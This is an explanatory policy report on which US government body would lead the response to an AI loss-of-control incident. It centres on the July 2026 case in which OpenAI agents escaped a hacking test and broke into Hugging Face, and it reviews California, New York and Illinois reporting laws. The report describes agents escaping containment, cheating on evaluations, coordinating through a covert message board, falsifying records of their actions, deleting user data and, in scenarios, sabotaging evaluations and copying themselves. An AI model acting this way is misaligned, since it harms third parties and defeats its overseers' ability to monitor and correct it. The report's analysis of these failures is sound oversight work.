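# Which Government Agency Leads the Response to an AI Loss-of-Control Incident

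## What a loss-of-control incident is and what leading a response involves

An AI loss-of-control incident is an event in which an AI system acts outside what its developer or operator intended and human oversight fails to restrain it, at least for a time. Researchers wrote about such events as hypothetical scenarios for years. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, and took what OpenAI described as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Governments now have to expect more such incidents, and it is unclear who in government would take charge. The United States has agencies for cyberattacks, agencies for defective products and an agency for disasters, each working under its own statutes, and Congress wrote most of those statutes without considering software that acts on its own. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues,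 2024) had already urged the federal government to decide which department would be responsible for what in an AI emergency.

### Agents, misalignment and lost control

The systems at issue are mostly AI agents. An agent is a model connected to tools (a web browser, a command line, perhaps a payment account) so that it can act on computers by itself. A person sets the task, and the agent may then work for hours without anyone approving each small step.

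Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. It can arise in ordinary training, without anyone tampering, because developers reward behaviour that looks right instead of writing out an agent's goals as rules. The system may then learn a goal that is close to the intended one but not the same. For example, an agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them. In the *Loss of Control Playbook* from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) also allow for "pure malfunctions", breakdowns with no wrong goal behind them, which they expect to occur now and then even if researchers solve the alignment problem. Either misalignment or a malfunction can start an incident, but a misaligned model is only a hazard unless its operators' oversight also fails.

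That failure is central to the definition in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for the research institute RAND by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025). It covers situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Definitions differ on how bad the results must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires only that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned survey by a large group of experts, required that there be no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues point out that a coding agent that wiped a company's production database against instructions could meet the Code's definition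 but would not meet the report's.

Stix and colleagues read 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 whose outcomes they could estimate in dollars. They then defined three degrees. "Deviation" covers harm that is small and easy to stop, with losses below about $1.4 billion. That figure is the $1 billion threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data in a 2011 federal risk assessment, adjusted for inflation. "Bounded" loss of control exceeds $1.4 billion in losses and does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is total and permanent, with human extinction as the main example. Eight of the twelve scenarios were bounded and four strict. Since none of the scenarios fell below the $1.4 billion level, the researchers do not count deviations as loss of control, though they grant that some may be early warnings.

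That suits research on catastrophes better than it suits a duty officer, who has to act before anyone knows how much damage has been done. The scale also has a weakness. Its two axes are severity and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm, but Stix and colleagues lacked data and used the same dollar estimate for both. Their graph therefore has no proper place for an AI system that has done little damage so far but that nobody can switch off, even though a government would very much want to hear about such a system early. The wider meaning, which includes deviations, is more useful for deciding who responds. Severity then helps determine how large the response should be.

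Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, one party can lose control while another keeps it. A customer whose agent is deleting files has lost control of it, but the developer running the model on its own servers can probably still cut it off. An official handling the incident needs to know early who can still stop the system.

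### Misuse and outside attack

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and classes loss of control as a malfunction. In malicious use, or misuse, a person uses AI to pursue a harmful aim. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber-defence agency of the United States, issued an alert about misuse on November 30, 2026. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that CISA warned of attackers using AI agents to hit more organisations at greater speed, with otherwise familiar methods. These attacks are misuse, however autonomous the tools are, because a criminal or a foreign service launched them.

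An outside attack on the AI system is another, separate kind of incident. A thief may copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Or an attacker may hide text in a web page so that an agent reading the page treats the text as instructions, which is called prompt injection.

In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test "super intelligence" (SI), their name for frontier AI. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST (the federal standards agency), the NSA (the signals-intelligence agency) and CISA, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action, so the agencies do not treat prompt injection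 or a deliberate backdoor as the primary cause of a control incident.

This distinction is clear in theory but can be hard to apply during an incident. A company that finds an agent inside its network sees much the same intrusion whether or not somebody directed the agent, and the evidence of who did, if anyone, may be in another firm's logs. A government that assigned attacks to one agency and accidents to another would have to pick the agency before it knew which it was dealing with.

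### Why safety law and security law grew apart

The law separated safety from security long before AI. Safety law deals with harm from a faulty thing, such as a boiler that bursts or a car whose brakes fail. The maker usually understands the product best and can fix it, and publicity helps by warning other owners. Legislatures therefore set up regulators that write standards, collect injury reports and order recalls. Security law deals with harm from an adversary who, unlike a fault, hides, adapts to each defence and uses what the defenders publish. Police, prosecutors, intelligence services and armed forces carry it out, often in secret, and treat the owner of a damaged system as a victim who needs help. An AI that misbehaves without an attacker has features of both. Its maker meant no harm, as with a faulty car, but it may search for weaknesses and get round barriers as a burglar would.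 Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly tell a test from real use, so an inspection can miss the fault.

Loss-of-control incidents fit poorly into the usual classifications. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates intentional harms (harm by design, misuse, attacks on AI systems) from unintentional ones (AI failures, failures of human oversight, harm from how organisations integrate a system). Harm caused by a misaligned agent counts as unintentional because no person intended it, but to the victim it may look just like a deliberate break-in.

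*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a mild example that came to light in October 2026. Anthropic had set a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems. The incident involved no intruder for a security officer to pursue and no injury for a product regulator to act on. An episode involving OpenAI's agents and a German wiki was similarly hard to classify. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the EU code that OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and the episode fitted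 neither category cleanly.

Government planning still follows the old division, though with the boundary in different places. NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, describe plans for one workstream on cyberattacks against AI systems and a second on "misuse and malfunction". A misaligned agent would fall into the second along with misuse, though the October guidance separates the two.

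### The jobs in a response

"Leading" a response can mean receiving notice of the incident, classifying it, coordinating the response, compelling the developer to act, containing the system or investigating what happened. One body does not have to do all six jobs.

An agency has to learn of an incident before it can respond. Wasil and colleagues wanted at least one government hotline with staff who could recognise an AI emergency. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for AI companies to flag incidents. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergency planning, says that "reporting is not response", since a report does not stop an incident by itself.

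Somebody must then decide what kind of event it is and how serious, since that choice determines which plan and which statutes apply. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms). The institute's later piece, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, uses the same scale and lists the intrusion at Hugging Face as its first indication of the risk. Such a scale helps track how far the danger has advanced, but it doesn't help an official choose an agency.

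Coordinating means making sure the agencies and companies share the same information and deciding who does what. Compelling means making an unwilling developer hand over logs, admit inspectors or stop a model. Containing the system means revoking its credentials, isolating the machines and, if necessary, shutting the model down. The October guidance assigns containment to the organisation running the agent, which is sensible as long as that organisation can still shut the agent down. Gruetzemacher (2026), in a framework for managing such incidents, treats containment as only half of the response, with neutralising the threat as the other half. Investigators also have to establish why the system acted as it did. The cause matters beyond the single incident because thousands of customers may be running the same model and could experience the same failure.

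Governments use the term "lead agency" for the body that coordinates a response, which may have no power to command the companies involved. A president can direct federal departments to share information and follow one agency's plan, but this does not by itself oblige a private company to do anything. A company can lawfully refuse to open its logs or switch off its model unless a statute, a regulation or a court order requires it to comply. This matters little in most cyberattacks, because the company is the victim and wants help. In a loss-of-control incident, the company may be the source of the harm, with a valuable product to keep running and lawsuits to consider. After a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed clarifying coordination and responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

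### Four cases

Four cases, each awkward for the law in a different way, make it possible to compare the legal routes.

In Case A, agents leave a test environment and break into another company. The Hugging Face incident is the nearest real example, but agents have also acted without permission during government testing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines frontier models for the British government, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026. AISI found that in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations, 19 in all. Most of the behaviour came from an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Scientific American. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, which was no doubt easier because it was running the agents. Case A has an outside victim and a break-in,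 which is a familiar act under cyber law, but it has no attacker.

In Case B, probably the most familiar kind, an agent using only permissions it already has destroys data or moves money against its operator's wishes. The OECD incident monitor's entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that the model GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and whole operational databases without consent. Stix and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI agent, Operator, which bought an item when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Because the operator granted the agent its access in Case B, any law that requires unauthorised access becomes hard to apply.

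In Case C, a model inside the developer's network sabotages work or copies itself, and no outsider is harmed. This happens during internal deployment, when a developer uses a model within the company before or without releasing it publicly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how a misaligned agent with an employee's level of access could poison training data or plant a backdoor in the next model, and could sabotage the evaluations that would have exposed the problem. In a 2024 scenario by Wasil and colleagues, a company's safety team fears that its model will soon hack its way out of the secure research space and copy itself to a remote data centre. No outside victim will alert the authorities, and the developer may fail to notice the incident even though it may be the only party that could.

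In Case D, which comes from the scenario literature, copies of a model run on rented servers in several countries and nobody controls them. The response jobs are more completely separated here than in any other case. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. The developer can switch off its own servers, but the copies will keep running. A shutdown order would have to go to the cloud companies renting out the machines, some of which may not know what they are hosting, and it would need a legal basis in each country.

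## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The nearest real example of Case A happened in July 2026, during a routine OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products so that the results would show the models' full ability. Agents running on two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for ways to cheat on the test. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the think tank IAPS, calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company from start to finish on their own. The two companies handled nearly all of the response, and very little is public about what any federal agency did.

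### Warning signs from May to early July

In its August 26 technical report, OpenAI traced the trouble back to the spring. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file used a software service on OpenAI's network to leave a note for other agents. Agents that were supposed to work separately then began using the service as a message board. On May 26, agents reached the open internet without permission. An internal team noticed both behaviours at about that time.

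On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents used the service so heavily that it went down. On July 5 responders found that the service had been compromised at the administrator level, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The evaluations resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments.

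OpenAI had a small version of the problem that governments have. One team had seen agents behaving strangely, but a different group handled the alert in July. That group's leaders did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, so they repaired a compromised server and let the tests continue. OpenAI has since conceded that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It also had a monitor that reads models' written reasoning as they work, which might have helped, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the monitor's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

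### The escape, the intrusion and the two disclosures

The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in third-party software that OpenAI hosted in its research environment. Accounts of the timing differ slightly. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) relies mainly on people familiar with the investigation, while the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* gives dates from Hugging Face's later analysis.

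| Event | OpenAI's date | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet | July 8 | Around July 9 for the attempted escape (Reuters, Covino and colleagues) |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 11 to 13 (Reuters, from a Hugging Face co-founder); July 9 to 13 for the hacking as a whole (Washington Examiner) |
| Hugging Face discloses a break-in | July 16 | No disagreement |
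| OpenAI notices suspicious activity | July 19 | The weekend of July 18 and 19 (Reuters); July 18 or 19 (Covino and colleagues) |
| The companies connect their investigations | July 20 | On or around July 20 (Reuters) |
| OpenAI discloses its role | July 21 | No disagreement |

The first difference may arise because the two accounts date different events. OpenAI dates the first successful contact with an outside website to July 8, but it also describes an agent getting past its network controls on the night of July 9, which may be the event Reuters' sources meant.

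OpenAI did not at first connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. On July 17, after reading about the break-in, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. The agents were still active inside OpenAI's network at that point and went on to gain full control of a research cluster. The alert on July 19 concerned that activity and had no apparent link to Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

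In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Reuters reported four days later that OpenAI had not noticed the activity until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and called the FBI. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI did find the activity in its own systems, but only six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story had "several inaccuracies" and did not respond when asked what they were.

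### Who detected and contained it

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and on its own. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI-assisted system for sorting security alerts flagged the compromise. Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials. They first tried to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. It also brought in outside forensic specialists.

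Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model was running or whether a person had directed it. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated. On July 16, the event looked to outsiders like a crime by an unknown attacker, and Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement as one. OpenAI had not yet checked its logs, which contained the evidence that nobody had directed the agent.

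OpenAI contained the incident at its source. It began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert, and over the next day it removed accounts that the agents had created and cut the test environment's outside connections. Shutting down the models took longer. By July 23, OpenAI's staff reported that everything running on the family of research models involved had stopped, and on July 25 the company halted all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On July 29 it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed. OpenAI therefore needed ten days from the first alert to find and stop every version, even though it was cooperative and working on its own servers. A government shutdown order would also have depended on OpenAI's inventory of its models.

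Finding and warning other victims also fell to OpenAI. By July 28 it had identified four accounts on four other services that agents had used during the incident, and it said it would notify the owners of the services directly. Axios reported in *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that one of the accounts belonged to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. OpenAI also told JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited, about the flaws.

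### The outside investigators

OpenAI hired outside lawyers and used CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, to check its main findings. It asked METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study dangerous capabilities and the control of AI systems, to examine the models' behaviour. The three investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

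The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway, mostly because they thought it would help the group cheat. Agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. In every case they saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Even so, any official who obtained a developer's transcripts after such an incident would need to check them against other records.

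The investigation was limited to June 26 to July 13, and most of the work concerned July 7 to 13, the period Fortune (2026) gives. Wijk and colleagues could not look into the earlier episodes in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. It is probably a good precedent for companies that want to be examined, but the investigators were there at OpenAI's invitation and could not demand the records from May or from July 19.

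### What federal agencies did

The FBI knew about the break-in before OpenAI understood its own role in it. Hugging Face wrote on July 16 that it had reported the break-in to law enforcement agencies, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Hugging Face had already called the FBI when OpenAI contacted it. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation.

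The White House knew of the incident within days of OpenAI's disclosure, if not earlier. An official said that Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to a Reuters report cited in Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. The Fox Business article does not say who briefed him. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Washington the following week to push for a speedy rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Axios expected him to meet officials from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department. Officials may well have asked about Hugging Face, but no account of the meetings confirms it.

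There is even less public evidence about the role of CISA or of CAISSI, NIST's AI centre (called CAISI in earlier documents). Neither appears in the companies' descriptions of their response. OpenAI's report lists its lawyers, CrowdStrike, the two nonprofits, Hugging Face and JFrog as the outside parties the company worked with, but no government body. Someone may still have called CISA, since companies and agencies often share information privately. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI told any agency before it told the public, whether CISA or CAISSI gave any help, or whether any federal official took charge of coordinating the response.

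OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the incident. Covino and colleagues write that no federal rule requires companies to report on internal models or incidents, and they think the event probably fell below the thresholds in state law. Public knowledge of the incident therefore depended on the two companies choosing to publish. OpenAI has since drawn up a protocol for misalignment incidents, with triggers for escalation and clearer rules about who may stop a run. Its outline provides for notifying affected parties "where appropriate" but doesn't mention notifying a government.

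### The reaction of Congress

Members of Congress asked questions that the agencies had not publicly asked. The first letter came on July 31 from Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the chairman and senior Democrat of the House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity. They requested a briefing, without setting a deadline, and expressed concern that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the activity in real time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

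Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 other House members signed a much more detailed letter on August 10, containing 23 questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Several were about who had been responsible for notifying whom. The members asked what rules OpenAI had for reporting such incidents to law enforcement and to governments, whether it had followed them, and whether it had told CISA about the software flaws its models had discovered. They also asked how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to any government body.

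OpenAI answered on August 31, a week late, and mostly pointed to material that it and others had already published. On September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. OpenAI had not released the logs. On whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any agency, Casar wrote, "Your response names none." He asked for full answers by September 15. In a separate letter with 18 members, he had also asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to hold open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026).

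In a September 9 letter, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and asked whether the company had refused METR or Redwood any information they requested (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation at about the same time. A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle dates his letter September 9, while CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* dates it Tuesday, September 8. Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and demanded internal documents and answers to 16 questions by October 1, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI told CyberScoop that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

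Hawley chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, while the first House letter came from a subcommittee on cybersecurity. Congress had not decided what kind of event this was either, and each subcommittee took it up under its existing jurisdiction.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30 titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Researchers and legal scholars advised the senators on guardrails for AI and on how to harden the government's own computer systems (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, but such liability does little to decide who takes charge during an incident.

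Congress can compel answers by subpoena, but its September requests were voluntary on their face, and Altman faced no immediate penalty for refusing to appear. On September 29 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. It asked the court for an injunction, a binding order that would bar the company and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

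### Other incidents that summer

OpenAI has had other incidents besides the Hugging Face break-in. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". Researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on the abandoned German wiki discussed earlier, from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the site to communicate for weeks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, and did not say when it had learned of the activity. If the employees' account is right, the usual assumption that developers will disclose incidents they know about is too optimistic.

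Evaluators outside the labs also had incidents. According to Casar's August letter, Irregular, a firm that tests models for OpenAI, found that models had reached the internet after being told they had no access, through a setup mistake and by exploiting a security flaw. The letter also attributes two unsanctioned actions in the British AISI's cyber tests to GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI contained the incident quickly, but it was running those agents itself, so this is weak evidence of what it could do about an incident inside a private lab.

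Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models "hacked unsuspecting companies without Anthropic's knowledge", as *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) describes them. The visible government response resembled the one to OpenAI. Casar and 21 other members of Congress wrote to Anthropic on August 10, and the company replied on August 24. In his follow-up, Casar said Anthropic still had not answered some questions, including what internal rules it has for reporting such incidents to the affected companies and the government.

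## Who must be told: incident reporting under state law

Casar asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their own reporting rules because there were few federal ones. Apart from CIRCIA, a federal statute on reporting cyber incidents, the closest thing to a legal duty to tell the government about a loss of control is in state laws from California, New York and Illinois. All three require developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office, and they define that term in the same words. Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

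### Who reports, to whom and how fast

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires "frontier developers" to report incidents. These are companies or people who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers face a penalty for failing to report. A company that merely uses someone else's model does not have to report incidents, although any member of the public may.

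New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) use the same thresholds. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. OpenAI's agents first reached an outside website two days later.

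| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
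| Maximum penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

The difference in deadlines would have mattered in July. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20. If the event was reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 4, six days after OpenAI shut down the last of the model versions it had missed. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by July 23, while versions of the model were still running. Neither deadline would have helped during the intrusion, because both periods start only when the developer learns of the incident.

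All three laws set a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to tell "an authority" suited to the incident, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. None of the laws specifies which authority. The developer therefore chooses which agency to tell first in the most urgent cases, and it could reasonably choose the FBI, the local police or a state emergency office.

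### What counts as a critical safety incident

An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any one of four categories:

- Theft: someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authority, and death or bodily injury results.
- Catastrophe: a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Injury: loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

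A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or assault without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

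The definition mentions loss of control by name, but none of the laws defines the term, and the injury category applies only after someone has been hurt or killed. A developer whose model escapes without injuring anyone or causing catastrophic damage has to report the escape only if the deception category applies.

### Did OpenAI have to report the July incident?

The Hugging Face break-in clearly falls outside the categories that depend on harm, because nobody was hurt and no account puts the damage near a billion dollars. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, so their conduct matches the definition of catastrophic risk in two respects, but the harm was smaller than the definition requires.

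Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each element of the remaining category, deception, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* for LawAI, a legal research group. They wrote in July, before OpenAI had published its technical report.

They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since the agents got round its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might just have used every means available to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The falsified records that the outside investigators later found make deception more plausible. OpenAI could reply that the agents meant to fool an automated scorer and not its staff, but the scorer was one of the ways OpenAI checked what its agents had done, so this element now looks fairly strong.

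The deception also has to occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena considered this requirement arguably met. The test, based on a benchmark called ExploitGym, was meant to draw out hacking skills on a set task in a closed environment, and as far as they knew, nobody had designed it to produce an attack on a real company. The statute's exception is for tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, which is a different behaviour from hacking, so it arguably does not apply just because OpenAI had switched off safeguards to see how well the models could break into things.

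The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena grant that autonomous hacking ability makes an AI system's actions potentially more consequential, but most improvements in capability do that too. Because little money was lost and no one was injured, they saw a large gap between this incident and the mass harm the statute describes. However, the deception category requires no actual harm, so it is presumably meant to catch warnings, and hundreds of agents joining an attack that they recognised as unethical is a more specific warning than a better test score. A state attorney general could reasonably make that argument in court, but the developer first decides whether to file, and its lawyers would have found respectable grounds for doubt.

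Arnold and Llerena conclude that the law arguably did not require a report, and Covino and colleagues had reached much the same view. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had earlier opposed SB 53, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have filed a report anyway, but outsiders could not easily find out because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law.

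### Data loss, sabotage and escaped copies

Case B, in which an agent misuses permissions it already has, is the clearest gap. An agent that deletes a company's database has injured no one, and the loss will almost never reach the billion-dollar threshold. If the agent then lies to its user about what it did, the deception category does not apply, because it covers only deception of the frontier developer. The same fault might destroy data at thousands of companies, but the billion dollars in losses must arise from "a single incident", and the laws do not specify whether thousands of deletions by one model could qualify. The customer has no duty to report either, so the state may not learn of the incident unless a victim volunteers the information.

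The deception category fits Case C much better. A model that secretly poisons training data or tampers with safety tests is subverting its developer's controls during real work, not in an evaluation. Catastrophic risk would again have to be shown, which is easier when the model has corrupted the evaluations meant to reveal dangerous behaviour in its successor. The deception category may also cover a model that copies its own weights to another machine, but the theft category would not unless somebody is injured.

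The states have a second source of information about Case C. Large frontier developers must send the state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The summary could mention sabotage that the developer did not consider a critical safety incident. However, quarterly summaries are too slow for an emergency, and they can cover only what the developer has noticed and assessed.

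The copies on rented servers in Case D have evaded their developer's control. That is one of the acts in the definition of catastrophic risk, but escape alone is not a reportable category. If the model got out by deceiving its developer, the developer would probably have to report it, since it would be hard to argue that uncontrolled copies in several countries do not increase catastrophic risk. If a thief released the weights instead, the model may not have deceived the developer, and the theft category applies only once someone is hurt. The cloud companies renting out the machines may be the first to see the copies running, but none of these laws requires them to report unless they are frontier developers themselves.

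### How wide the trigger should be

There are several reasons to keep reporting triggers narrow. Reporting takes time from people who may be busy containing the incident, and reports on unreleased models can expose trade secrets. Broad triggers would also produce false alarms. Arnold and Llerena cite a METR study which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. An office that received a report of every such attempt would have to sort through many trivial reports to find an urgent one.

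The number of serious events may be more manageable. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A state office could handle that many short reports. But the figure depends on what OpenAI counted as losing control, and a broad reporting trigger would also bring in reports from other developers.

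A more serious difficulty is that reporting duties give developers a reason to monitor their models less. A developer that watches its models closely will find more incidents, file more reports and attract more scrutiny than one that does not. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that if a risk assessment creates a duty to report but no law sets a minimum standard for assessments, a company has a reason to do fewer of them or do them badly. Narrow triggers do not remove this problem, since under all three laws the deadline depends on what the developer has discovered or has reason to believe. The reporting provisions would not have required OpenAI to run its reasoning monitor on the July evaluations.

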